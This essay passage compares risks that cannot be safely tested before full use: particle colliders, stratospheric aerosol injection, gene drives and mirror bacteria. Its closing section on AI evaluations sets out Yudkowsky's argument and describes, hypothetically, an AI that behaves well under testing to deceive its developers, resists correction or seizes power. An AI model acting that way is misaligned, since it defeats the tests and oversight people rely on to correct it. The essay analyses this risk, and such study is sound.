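Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem by looking at objects whose destruction would not have killed the observers. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole or a ball of strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and stars more than 10 billion years old are common. This puts an upper limit on the risk from black holes and strangelets, unless the destruction of one planet would also have destroyed the Earth. It puts no such limit on the risk of vacuum decay, because the bubble that vacuum decay creates expands at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming.

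For vacuum decay, they used the date Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If decay strikes at random with an average interval of τ, the chance that a region survives for a time *t* is e^(−*t*/τ). If τ were one billion years, regions that lasted until 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang would be only 0.7 percent (e⁻⁵) as common as regions that lasted until 4.1 billion years. Almost all observers would then live on planets that formed early, and Earth's late formation would be a strange coincidence. They combined this reasoning with estimates of when habitable planets formed, and ruled out an average interval shorter than 1.1 billion years with 99.9 percent confidence.

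The Brookhaven reviewers had estimated that any such disaster would occur naturally at least a thousand times as often as a collider would cause it. Dividing a natural rate of one in a billion years by a thousand gives a collider risk of less than 10⁻¹² a year. By Kent's way of counting, that is less than 0.01 expected deaths a year.

*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that the Earth's formation date generally gives no information about the rate of catastrophes. If catastrophes strike only planets that already exist, a planet formed late has the same chance of surviving its first few billion years as one formed early. The date matters only if the hazard also operates before the planet forms. This is a sound objection to using the date to estimate the risk from asteroids or strangelets. But vacuum decay would also destroy regions where planets might later have formed,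 and the extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper relies on the date only for that case.

Their result does not extend to most technologies. They exclude disasters that only human invention makes possible, such as nuclear war or engineered microorganisms, because nothing equivalent has ever happened in nature.

### Replies to the anthropic shadow

The same bias may affect estimates of natural disasters that nearly destroy humanity. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates it with a simple model in which a supervolcanic eruption had a 50 percent chance of occurring in some past period and humanity's ancestors had a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Of 100 possible histories, 50 have no eruption and 5 have an eruption with survivors. Observers therefore find traces of an eruption in 5 of 55 histories, or 9 percent, though the true chance was 50 percent.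 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom later named the missing part of the record the *anthropic shadow*.

Critics reply that survival is itself evidence. The philosopher John Leslie gives the example of a prisoner who survives a firing squad even though all the marksmen have fired. He could not have observed his own death, but he can still reasonably conclude that they probably meant to miss. Similarly, an Earth with a safe past is more likely if the risk was low. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the Earth was perfectly safe and that it had only a 1 percent chance of lasting this long. After learning that it did last, they should put the chance that it was dangerous at about 1 percent. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the anthropic shadow does not bias risk estimates based on the historical record.

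The disagreement depends partly on how many worlds there are. On the related question of whether humanity should expect to end soon, *How to Select Observers* (2020) finds no selection effect in the basic case, because nobody picked this world from a larger set for containing observers. This assumes that the Earth is the only relevant planet. If there are billions of others, some will survive even in a dangerous universe, so the fact that some planet survived is no evidence of safety. The fact that this planet survived may still be evidence, and philosophers disagree about which of the two facts observers should reason from.

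The dispute makes little practical difference for a new technology, because its safe record is too short to prove much either way. The reassurance about colliders comes from old white dwarfs and other natural records.

### The five dates

Neither fear led to a detected harm, so most of the dates are missing.

| Event | Ignition of the atmosphere | Planet-destroying collisions |
|---|---|---|
| First use | 1945 | 2000 at RHIC, 2009 at the LHC |
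| First warning | 1942 | 1999 for RHIC, though physicists had discussed vacuum decay by 1983 |
| First detected harm | None | None |
| First binding rule | None specific to this risk | None specific to this risk |
| Expected recovery | None possible | None possible |

If the atmosphere had ignited, people would have known immediately. A black hole trapped inside the Earth would at first be far too small to notice, and by the time anyone detected it, switching off the collider would no longer help.

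## Cooling the planet with stratospheric particles

Stratospheric aerosol injection is a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying sulphur dioxide or reflective particles into the stratosphere. The sulphur dioxide would turn into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, which reflect a little sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet in the same way, so there is little doubt that injection would cool it too. Sulphur from chimneys and ships also reflects sunlight, but it falls as acid rain within days or weeks. Particles in the stratosphere typically stay up for 12 to 18 months (Roberts 2026, *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*), so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. Injection would leave the carbon dioxide in the air and only mask the warming it causes.

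Nobody has tried to cool the planet with stratospheric particles at a scale that would change its temperature. Climate scientists disagree about whether a test smaller than full deployment could show how the climate would respond.

### The case against small tests

In 2010 the climate scientist Alan Robock and three colleagues argued that no test short of full-scale use would be informative. An aircraft can release some sulphur into clean air and follow the droplets for minutes or hours. A working programme would have to spray into air that already contained droplets, and theory suggests the new sulphur would make those droplets grow. Larger droplets reflect less sunlight for their weight, so the programme would need more sulphur for the same cooling. To measure how much more, researchers would need a lasting cloud, which winds would carry far beyond the test area. Even when the group simulated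 spraying only over the Arctic, the air cooled as far south as Cairo and the summer monsoon weakened in Africa and Asia.

Natural variation in the weather would also hide the effect of a small injection. The volcanoes Kasatochi, in 2008, and Sarychev, in 2009, released about 1.5 and 2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and nobody could detect a change in the climate. Robock's group thought a measurable response would require a large injection sustained for about a decade. In the models they cited, injecting 5 million tonnes a year lowered global temperature but also reduced summer rain in regions where more than two billion people live. A test of that size would therefore expose those people to the harm that researchers were testing for.

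### How strength trades against time

MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, replied that a weaker test could still measure some responses if researchers varied its strength on a known schedule, for example by switching it on and off every few years. A repeating pattern is easier to distinguish from gradual changes with other causes than a small, steady cooling is. The "off" years also serve as a rough substitute for a second, untreated Earth.

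The researchers ran twelve 500-year simulations in a British climate model, in which the sun dimmed and brightened in cycles of 2 to 64 years. They then compared how strongly temperature and rainfall followed the cycle with how much both vary naturally. The required length of a test follows from four steps.

1. Let *u* be the strength of the test, in watts of sunlight removed per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.7 watts per square metre. The response, or signal, grows in proportion to *u*.
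2. Random highs and lows partly cancel over time, so averaging over *N* years divides the noise by √*N*.
3. Let *s* be the ratio of signal to noise for a one-watt test, per year of testing. The uncertainty of the result, as a fraction of the effect itself, is then σ = 1/(*su*√*N*).
4. Solving for the number of years gives *N* = 1/(*su*σ)².

The table shows the results of this formula for a test of one watt per square metre, using the values of *s* that MacMynowski and colleagues found. The uncertainties are one standard deviation.

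| What researchers measure | *s* | Years for 50% uncertainty | Years for 25% uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | 0.83 | 6 | 23 |
| Rainfall over all land | 0.66 | 9 | 37 |
| Temperature in India | 0.33 | 37 | 147 |
| Rainfall in India | 0.27 | 55 | 220 |

Because the formula squares *u*, a test half as strong takes four times as long. At half a watt, measuring global temperature to within 25 percent would take more than ninety years. Weinberg's figure of 8 billion mice also comes from a squared term.

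Rainfall in one region is harder to measure than global temperature because a global average smooths out local weather. The Indian monsoon varies a great deal from year to year, and the signal-to-noise ratio for Indian rainfall is about a third of that for global temperature, so measuring it to the same relative accuracy takes about nine times as long. Even detecting a temperature change in a single area a few hundred kilometres across would take more than fifty years over most of the planet, and detecting a change in rainfall would take longer. These times are upper limits, since researchers who know what pattern of change to expect can detect it sooner.

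A shorter test could still rule out extreme responses. MacMynowski and colleagues calculated that ten years at 0.4 watts would give 90 percent confidence that the true response to forcing as strong as a doubling of carbon dioxide was no more than 1.5°C above the measured one. This limit is loose, because a measurement of 2.2°C, the value in their own model, would not rule out a response as high as 3.7°C, and climate scientists already thought a response above 3°C very unlikely.

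The reply succeeds for global temperature, since a two-decade test at about a quarter of the strength needed to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide would give a useful answer. But its results for Indian rainfall support Robock. It also does not address his point about droplet growth, because the simulations dimmed the sun directly and contained no droplets. MacMynowski and colleagues acknowledged that "sub-scale deployment" would be an accurate name for their tests. Neither side proposed a way to contain a test large enough to have measurable effects.

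### What researchers can learn without deployment

The best natural experiment is the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991. It put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and in 1992 the planet was about 0.5°C cooler. The Asian monsoon was also much weaker that summer. An El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that often reduces rainfall in Asia, had begun in 1991 and may have contributed.

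A single eruption like Pinatubo's differs from sustained injection. Its droplets fell out within a year or two, before the oceans had fully responded, so they cooled the planet less than a permanent cloud of the same thickness would. The sulphur also entered fairly clean air, so researchers could not observe how droplets grow when fresh sulphur keeps arriving.

A short pulse of cooling changes rainfall more per degree than lasting cooling does, because land cools faster than the sea and the monsoon depends on the temperature difference between them. In simulations by MacMynowski and colleagues, the change in Indian rainfall per degree of global cooling was up to seven times as large under a two-year cycle as under a slow, lasting change. Pinatubo is therefore a poor guide to how much rain India would lose under sustained injection. It is more useful for checking climate models, which should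 reproduce what happened after the eruption.

Pinatubo also depleted ozone, because chlorine reactions like those on polar clouds take place on sulphate droplets. The 2022 ozone assessment warned that geoengineering could reverse the ozone layer's recovery, according to the Daily Star's *Ozone layer on track to recovery within 4 decades*. In simulations that the assessment reviewed, twenty years of injecting enough particles to cool the planet by 0.5°C reduced October ozone over Antarctica to about 1990s levels. Continuing the injections would delay the ozone hole's recovery by 25 to 50 years. Starting later would do less damage, since less chlorine would remain. The 2026 assessment updates this work, according to NOAA.

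Laboratory work can measure how fast such reactions run and how droplets form and stick together. This work is cheap and contained, as it was for the ozone hole. Small outdoor releases can check whether a plume behaves as the laboratory results predict. Roberts notes that estimates of some basic aerosol physics still differ by a factor of two, so there is plenty left to check. Models then combine these results into a forecast for the whole planet.

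The releases under discussion are tiny compared with an eruption. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the British Parliament's science office, describes small experiments as releasing between one kilogram and one ton of material, and intermediate ones up to 1,000 tonnes. Even 1,000 tonnes is about a two-thousandth of what Sarychev released, and that eruption had no measurable effect on the climate.

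### Termination shock

If a large programme stopped suddenly, the particles would fall out within a year or two, but the greenhouse gases would remain. The warming that the particles had masked would return much faster than it would have built up without them. Researchers call this *termination shock*. Suppose injection had come to mask 1°C of warming over fifty years. After a sudden stop, much of that degree could return within a decade or two, leaving farmers and wildlife far less time to adapt.

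The particles disappear without any clean-up, but people would come to depend on the injections and could not safely stop them quickly. They would have to continue for as long as greenhouse gases stayed high, possibly for centuries unless someone removed the carbon dioxide, or else reduce the injections slowly over decades. This would matter most if the injections had a serious side effect, such as repeated failure of the monsoon, because stopping quickly would replace one harm with another. Robock's group also expected the companies and workers involved to lobby to keep the programme going.

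A milder version of this is already happening. According to Roberts, sulphur and other particles in the lower atmosphere mask around 0.5°C of warming, though estimates vary widely. Some of that warming is emerging as countries burn cleaner fuel.

In 2018 Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued that termination shock would be easier to prevent than people assume, because temperatures would take some months to rise noticeably after an interruption and any country with spare aircraft could resume spraying in that time. This argument is reasonable for an accident or a change of government, but weaker for a world war or a pandemic that grounded every fleet, when rapid warming would hit people already in serious trouble. The size of the shock also depends on how much warming the programme masks, so a brief, weak test would carry little of this risk.

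### Experiments, companies and bans

Public opposition has stopped experiments far too small to affect the climate. Researchers at Harvard, including David Keith, who co-wrote the 2011 reply to Robock, planned to release up to two kilograms of chalk dust from a balloon. In 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation called off the first flight, which would have tested equipment and released nothing, after the Saami Council and environmental groups objected. Harvard ended the project in 2024. According to LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*, researchers have completed only two outdoor aerosol releases since 2008, one in Russia and one in Britain.

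Britain has since become an important public funder. Its research agency ARIA is supporting five small outdoor experiments on various ways of cooling the planet. In one, according to ARIA's 2025 announcement, a balloon would carry milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere and bring it back so that researchers could see how it had changed. The British government opposes deployment and says it has no plans for it. POST puts worldwide research funding from 2007 to 2025 at about $340 million, half of it public. More than $60 million came from companies or philanthropists in 2025.

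Much of that probably went to one company, Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up that raised $60 million in venture capital. LatestLY quotes Cynthia Scharf of the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, who worries about private money "that's not accountable to anyone". A smaller company, Make Sunsets, has released 213 balloons filled with sulphur dioxide since 2022 and sells them as "cooling credits". The releases are too small to cool anything measurably, but they prompted Mexico to announce a ban in 2023. Tennessee banned such releases in 2024 and Florida in 2025.

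POST's contributors were concerned that no binding international agreement deals specifically with this research, although other laws may cover particular substances or places. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that researchers, advocates and funders met behind closed doors in Iceland in November 2026 to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate. Such secrecy is unlikely to win over the groups whose objections stopped the Swedish flight.

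### The five dates

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| First use | None at a scale that would cool the planet; small commercial releases since 2022 |
| First warning | By 2006, for rapid warming after a sudden stop |
| First detected harm | None |
| First binding rule | Tennessee's ban in 2024, after Mexico announced one in 2023; no dedicated international agreement |
| Expected recovery | One to two years for the particles; up to 50 years' delay for the Antarctic ozone layer in simulations |

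### What a safe small test would leave unknown

The most detailed plan for testing in stages comes from Reflective, a non-profit that wants to speed up this research. Its head, Gruener (2026), writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that after six decades nobody can say whether the world could ever use injection responsibly or should rule it out. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* starts with existing evidence, then moves to small outdoor experiments, which would take four to eight years and cost $70 million to $150 million. Reflective estimates that these would reduce the uncertainty about how well injection cools the planet by about 25 percent. The next phase would check how particles spread around the globe and cost up to $1.14 billion. Reflective estimates that it would reduce the uncertainty by about 66 percent.

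These estimates come from an organisation that promotes the research and cover only the strength of the cooling. A one-tonne release is safe because it changes almost nothing outside its own plume, so researchers cannot use it to learn how droplets grow in a permanent cloud or how a cooler planet affects the monsoon. Even a global test that switched the injections on and off in different years would show only changes in the parts of the climate that respond within a few years, such as clouds, water vapour and snow. Changes in ocean circulation can take decades to emerge.

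In Reflective's plan, the search for unexpected effects on the climate starts in the last phase, once cooling has begun. If the Indian monsoon failed three years later, researchers would probably be unable to tell farmers whether the injections had caused it.

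## Gene drives and mirror bacteria

A gene drive is a stretch of DNA that an animal passes on to more than half of its offspring. It can spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Researchers hope to use gene drives against malaria mosquitoes and invasive pests, but nobody has released an engineered one into the wild. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, would consist of mirror images of the molecules in all known life.

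A field trial with a few hundred organisms may become the full release because organisms multiply, whereas a small release of sulphur into the stratosphere stays small. Nobody can recall the organisms afterwards, just as a company cannot recall an AI model after publishing its weights.

### How a gene drive spreads

Most animals have two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and pass on one at random. A new gene on one chromosome therefore reaches about half of the offspring. A gene drive changes these odds with CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. The drive contains the genes for this tool. In an animal that inherits the drive from only one parent, it works as follows.

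1. The tool cuts the matching chromosome, the one without the drive.
2. The cell repairs the break by copying from the intact chromosome, and copies the drive along with it.
3. Both chromosomes now carry the drive, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Let *q* be the share of gene copies in the population that carry the drive. If the animals mate at random, a share *q*² of them inherit the drive from both parents and 2*q*(1 − *q*) from one. If the copying always works and the drive doesn't harm the animals, both groups pass on only the drive. Its share in the next generation is *q*² + 2*q*(1 − *q*), which equals 1 − (1 − *q*)². The table starts with a share of 1 percent.

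| Generation | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene drive | 1% | 3.9% | 14.9% | 47.4% | 92.4% | 99.4% |
| Ordinary harmless gene | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Malaria mosquitoes can go through nine generations in less than a year, though a drive would need longer to cross a continent.

A drive can spread even if it harms its carriers. While it is rare, nearly all carriers mate with animals that lack it. If carriers have *w* times as many offspring as other animals and pass the drive to a share *d* of them, the number of carriers grows by a factor of 2*dw* per generation. For an ordinary gene, *d* is one half, so the factor is *w* and a harmful gene declines. If *d* is 0.95, the factor is 1.9*w*, and the drive spreads unless it cuts the carriers' offspring by almost half. The research consortium Target Malaria relies on this effect. In its main design, a female that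 inherits the drive from both parents lays no eggs, so the population shrinks as the drive spreads.

### Spread from small releases

Sometimes the cell repairs the cut by joining the loose ends, which can alter the sequence so that the tool no longer recognises it. That copy is then resistant to the drive, and several studies had suggested that such resistance would stop gene drives from spreading far in the wild. Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, tested this with mathematical models based on the measured performance of existing drives. They found that resistance keeps a drive from taking over a large population completely, but that even the least effective drives reported at the time would probably spread widely first. A small release would often be enough for a drive to invade the local population, and then other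 populations connected to it by very few migrants.

The US National Academies had tentatively endorsed contained field trials of gene drives, but Noble and colleagues warned that such trials could spread the drive beyond the intended area. They thought self-propagating drives were best suited to aims such as malaria prevention, where the goal is to reach every wild population of the target species.

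Their models cover drives that alter a population. A drive that sterilises females might wipe out a local population before any carriers leave it, so the results do not transfer directly to Target Malaria's mosquitoes. A drive that spreads is also not necessarily harmful, since it might do little and then die out. But the results are strong enough that anyone who calls a field trial of a self-propagating drive contained should have to prove it.

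A gene drive could spread beyond an island, even though islands look like natural test sites. New Zealand plans to eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050, and was reportedly considering gene drives. Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, warned of accidental spread and called for open international discussion first. Esvelt, who also worked on the models, had been among the first to propose CRISPR gene drives. Rats travel on ships, and the possum that New Zealand wants to eliminate is a protected native animal in Australia. A few stowaways, or one person deliberately moving animals, could carry the drive across the sea.

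### The rabbit virus on Wardang Island

In 1995 a rabbit virus escaped from a quarantined field trial on an Australian island. Thomas Austin had introduced rabbits to Australia for hunting in 1859, and they became a plague. In the 1950s the myxoma virus killed millions, but the survivors' descendants were resistant. By 1995 Australia had an estimated 300 million rabbits, according to *Rabbit calicivirus*, an account by CSIRO, the national science agency.

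CSIRO scientists turned to a calicivirus that had kept rabbit numbers down in Europe. They spent several years in a high-security laboratory checking that it infected only rabbits. In March 1995 they began field trials on Wardang Island, about 4 kilometres off South Australia, to find out how well the virus killed wild rabbits and how long it lasted. They quarantined a square kilometre and built pens around individual warrens. Workers checked the fences every day, tested the blood of rabbits outside the pens, and trapped and sprayed insects. The scientists planned to release the virus in 1998 if the results were good.

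The virus escaped after six months. Meat & Livestock Australia's *Analysis of the Spread of Rabbit Calicivirus from Wardang Island* (1996) links the escape to an experiment that began on 13 September. Warm weather from 18 to 20 September brought out more insects, and a light westerly wind was blowing. The virus first reached rabbits that the researchers kept elsewhere in the quarantine area to detect spread, and by October it was on the mainland. CSIRO's *Myxomatosis to control rabbits* names bushflies or mosquitoes as the most likely carriers. The trial had started in the southern autumn, so most of the months before the escape were cold, with fewer insects, and provided little evidence about the risk of spread in spring.

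Within two weeks of the escape to the mainland, researchers found the virus in the Flinders Ranges, more than 300 kilometres to the north. According to *The initial impact of rabbit hemorrhagic disease on European rabbit populations* (1998), it killed 95 percent of the rabbits at a study site there in November. By December it was in Queensland. *The impact of rabbit haemorrhagic disease on wild rabbit (Oryctolagus cuniculus) populations* (Story, Berman and colleagues, 2004) estimates that it crossed that state at a rate of at least 91 kilometres a month. The early effects there varied greatly and included an 81 percent rise in rabbit density. Across Australia, rabbit numbers fell by about 60 percent.

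The escape did limited damage because Australia had wanted the virus to spread, and researchers had already tested it on other species in the laboratory. But the virus had crossed half the country before anyone had finished the field trial or decided what to do with its results. The government approved deliberate releases in 1996. In 1997 New Zealand's government refused permission to import the same virus, and within a few months farmers had smuggled it in and spread it.

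### Drives that stop by themselves

Some gene drives should stay local or fade away. A *daisy-chain* drive consists of several parts, each of which boosts the inheritance of the next. Nothing boosts the first part, so it gradually disappears, and the later parts lose their advantage one after another. A *threshold-dependent* drive spreads only if it exceeds a certain share of the population. If the threshold is 30 percent, a few stray carriers in the next valley are not enough to spread the drive there. *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems* (Champer, Kim and colleagues, 2020) modelled several designs that combine such thresholds with less risk of resistance.

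A threshold is hard to rely on because it depends on how well carriers survive and breed in the wild. *Threshold Dependent Gene Drives in the Wild* (Backus and Delborne, 2019) shows that a small error in estimating this can completely change the outcome. In the paper's example, a drive that looks safely confined becomes highly risky once the uncertainty is included. Researchers can measure survival in cages, but predators, weather and competition will differ outside, so the safety of the first release depends on a number they can measure properly only afterward.

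Another proposal is to release a second drive that overwrites a harmful one. *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* points out that this would leave the cutting machinery in the population permanently. A second drive also could not bring back a population that had already died out.

Another drawback of limited drives is that they need larger, repeated releases, which may be feasible on an island but would be a huge undertaking across tropical Africa. They may be most useful as a test. If a short-lived drive removed the mosquitoes from a few villages, ecologists could see what happened to the animals that eat them, and the mosquitoes could return from surrounding areas.

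### From the cage to the field

The World Health Organization's framework for testing modified mosquitoes moves from laboratory cages to confined field trials, then to larger open releases and finally to long-term monitoring. Target Malaria has made good progress on the cage stage. News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* reports that the project's sterilising drive controlled mosquito populations in large cages over a year. In December 2025 Target Malaria published results for a version that also produces mostly males, which eliminated caged populations without any resistance appearing.

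Cage trials can miss rare events such as resistance because cages hold far fewer mosquitoes than a river valley does. If none of 10,000 caged mosquitoes becomes resistant, the rule of three excludes only rates above 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a wild population of 100 million would contain 30,000 resistant mosquitoes. Resistance would more likely make the drive fail than make it dangerous, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare side effect.

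An intermediate step is to release modified mosquitoes that have no gene drive. This lets researchers practise breeding, releasing and tracking mosquitoes and working with the people who live nearby, while ordinary inheritance limits the modification's spread. These releases do not show how a drive behaves in the wild, so the decision to release the first one still depends on cage experiments and models.

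Delay can also do harm. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, so if a drive would prevent even a tenth of these deaths, each year of further testing means about 61,000 preventable deaths. Federica Bernardini, a researcher at Imperial College London who works on the project, says environmental studies do not suggest that the target mosquitoes are essential to food chains. Ali Tapsoba, who represents a coalition of critics in Burkina Faso, expects unpredictable consequences and wants a moratorium. No gene drive has yet eliminated these mosquitoes anywhere, so neither of them can cite direct evidence of what would follow.

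### Field programmes and votes

Burkina Faso suspended Target Malaria's work in August 2025 and later ended it, citing biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. The project replied that it had complied with national law since 2012. According to UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions*, which relays a November 2026 report by SciDev.Net, Target Malaria now hopes to begin field trials of a gene drive by 2030. Uganda has approved the import, for controlled studies, of a strain that produces mostly males and has no gene drive. LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* describes another study of modified mosquitoes without a gene drive.

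Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, wants African countries to assess the evidence themselves, own the data and make the final decision. That is reasonable, but mosquitoes cross borders, so a country that approves a self-propagating drive may also be deciding for its neighbours.

Efforts to win a worldwide moratorium have failed. In 2018 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity called for precaution instead. In 2024 members of its biosafety protocol welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing gene drives case by case. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD COP 16 Outcome statement* (2024) called this a turning point. A year later the International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members are governments and conservation groups, narrowly voted down the motion *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems*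 (2025).

The Convention's members still disagree about how closely to watch the field. A draft decision from August, *Synthetic biology* (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2026), left open whether to "remind" or "urge" governments to take a precautionary approach. Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2026), in *CBD*, a report for the campaign group Third World Network, describe a dispute over a new expert group to assess the technology. Egypt, South Africa and Tanzania spoke for the group, and Argentina, Panama and Zimbabwe spoke against it. Governments adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on risk assessment of modified organisms at their conference in Yerevan in October 2026 (Convention on Biological Diversity, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature*, 2026).

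### Why mirror bacteria might be dangerous

Many biological molecules have a handedness, which chemists call *chirality*. The two forms have the same parts but, like a left and a right hand, cannot be turned to match. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Its internal chemistry should work as well as an ordinary bacterium's, because mirror-image molecules react with one another just as the originals do.

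Mirror bacteria would be dangerous if they came into contact with ordinary life, whose molecules interact according to their shape. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala et al., *Science*, 2024), 38 scientists argued that three kinds of defence might fail.

- **Immune systems** recognise bacteria by the shape of certain molecules, and use enzymes to cut up bacterial proteins and set off further defences. Both steps might work poorly against mirror molecules. The same could be true in animals and plants.
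- **Viruses that infect bacteria** need to attach to the cell and use its machinery. They could probably do neither with a mirror cell.
- **Microscopic predators** that eat bacteria might be unable to digest the mirror kind.

A mirror bacterium would not need to be unusually aggressive to cause harm. Many ordinary microbes are harmless only because healthy immune systems control them. If a mirror version could grow unchecked in soil, water and living bodies, people could not remove it.

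The scientists argued that mirror bacteria might find enough to live on because some nutrients have no handedness, even if most food in nature would have the wrong handedness for them. How fast the bacteria would grow, and whether they could compete with ordinary bacteria, is much less certain.

They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that the bacteria would not pose extraordinary dangers. Kate Adamala, the lead author, had worked towards mirror cells herself. She says in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that she now fears irreversible ecological damage and loss of life.

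### A test that requires the organism

The most direct way to find out whether immune systems can fight a mirror bacterium would be to make one and expose animals to it. Laboratories would then have to contain it indefinitely, because it would have no natural enemies. A high-security laboratory is far more secure than an island, but the rabbit virus escaped its island despite fences, sprays and daily checks. The experiment would also prove that the organism can be built.

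Immunologists can safely test how immune cells respond to isolated mirror molecules, which, unlike mirror bacteria, do not multiply. These tests resemble the laboratory measurement of chlorine reactions on ice, but they are less likely to be decisive, because infection depends on how a living cell grows and changes inside its host.

Mirror bacteria could cause a catastrophe only if they found food, survived outside the laboratory and overcame or avoided every important defence. One reliable barrier that applied everywhere, such as a shortage of usable food, would therefore be strong evidence that the risk is small. An immune response in mice would not be, because other animals or plants might lack it.

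### Doubts and useful research

Mirror bacteria are probably years away from being created. A 2024 release from the J. Craig Venter Institute, *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”*, puts them at least a decade away. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many of the steps turn out to be hard. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the warning, considers them "probably quite some ways off".

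Some scientists think this makes restrictions premature. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who works with mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms are still a remote prospect and that broad limits could hold back valuable research. Ordinary enzymes break mirror molecules down slowly, so drugs made from them might last longer in the body. Chemists can make such drugs without a living mirror cell, and "Confronting risks of mirror life," the warning published in *Science*, does not call for an end to that work.

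The disagreement is therefore mostly about which research to restrict. Research on mirror molecules and artificial cells may bring mirror bacteria closer even if nobody intends to make them. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide what to restrict and what only to monitor, and warns against impeding legitimate work on synthetic cells. Zhu's case against a ban is strong for mirror molecules in general but weaker for the finished organism, where little would be lost by waiting because the benefits are speculative and chemists can pursue many of them by other means.

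So far scientists have relied on restraint. Researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly rules out severe risks. Meetings in Paris and Manchester followed in 2025, and organisers planned another in Singapore. In May 2026 Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* reported that the voluntary halt was holding. The article attributes this to five conditions: scientists in the field agreed that nobody could contain the harm, no commercial money was involved, the community was small, no government was racing to be first, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own work. These reasons are plausible, but we can't tell from a single case whether all five were necessary. It also helped that nobody had to give up a working product.

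Supporters of the statement argue in Think Global Health that self-restraint is not enough, because it may be impossible to stop a determined person from misusing the technology once it is feasible. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* now explains the subject to officials, but no binding international rule specifically covers mirror organisms.

### The five dates

| Event | Gene drives | Mirror bacteria |
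|---|---|---|
| First use | None outside contained research | None |
| First warning | 2014, for CRISPR drives | 2024, for the detailed case |
| First detected harm | None | None |
| First binding rule | No worldwide rule specific to drives; general laws on modified organisms apply | None specific to them |
| Expected recovery | A few generations to never, depending on the design | None expected if they became established |

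A gene drive could be detected quickly, since a genetic test identifies it in a single captured mosquito. Mirror bacteria would be harder to find, because standard genetic tests use enzymes that cannot read mirror DNA.

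## Advanced AI and what tests before release can show

Developers can run a new AI model thousands of times before releasing it. They call a test of a model's abilities or behaviour an *evaluation*. The most closely tested systems are *frontier models*, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Evaluations find many faults, but researchers disagree about whether evaluations could also show that people were about to permanently lose control of a very capable AI. Some think the only real test of that would be to run such an AI.

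### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the best-known form of the argument in 2022. The edited version, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, concerns *alignment*, the work of making an AI pursue the aims its developers intended. The argument has four steps.

1. An AI far more capable than people could kill everyone if it had the wrong aims.
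2. Developers can safely try out their alignment methods only on systems too weak to do this.
3. A stronger system has options that the weaker ones lacked, and may have faults that never appeared in them.
4. So the methods must work the first time anyone uses them on a system strong enough to do the harm.

Yudkowsky calls this the "first critical try". He accepts that researchers can learn a great deal from weaker systems, and he expects that ordinary science would solve alignment given a hundred years and unlimited retries. He thinks most of the danger comes from having no retries. Competition adds a deadline, since he expects several other developers to reach the same level within about two years of the first.

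The third step needs the most support. Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that behaves well during testing in order to deceive its developers, which only a fairly capable system could do. He guesses that about half of the problems of very capable systems would first appear after this one. Nobody has a list of these problems, so his estimate is weak evidence. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee every dangerous one, reproduce it in the right form and find a solution that still worked on a stronger system.

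Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, develop the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide AI development into Before, when an AI could not kill everyone or resist correction, and After, when it could. Their online supplement, which a commenter copied into the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, compares testing an AI with testing Bob, a colleague who might become dictator of a country. Making Bob the pretend dictator of a town would prove little, because the townspeople are watching and can still dismiss him. Researchers could try to convince an AI that it had a real chance to seize power. But to know whether the trick had worked, and whether a more capable successor would react the same way, they would need a theory of how the AI thinks, and nobody has tested such a theory.

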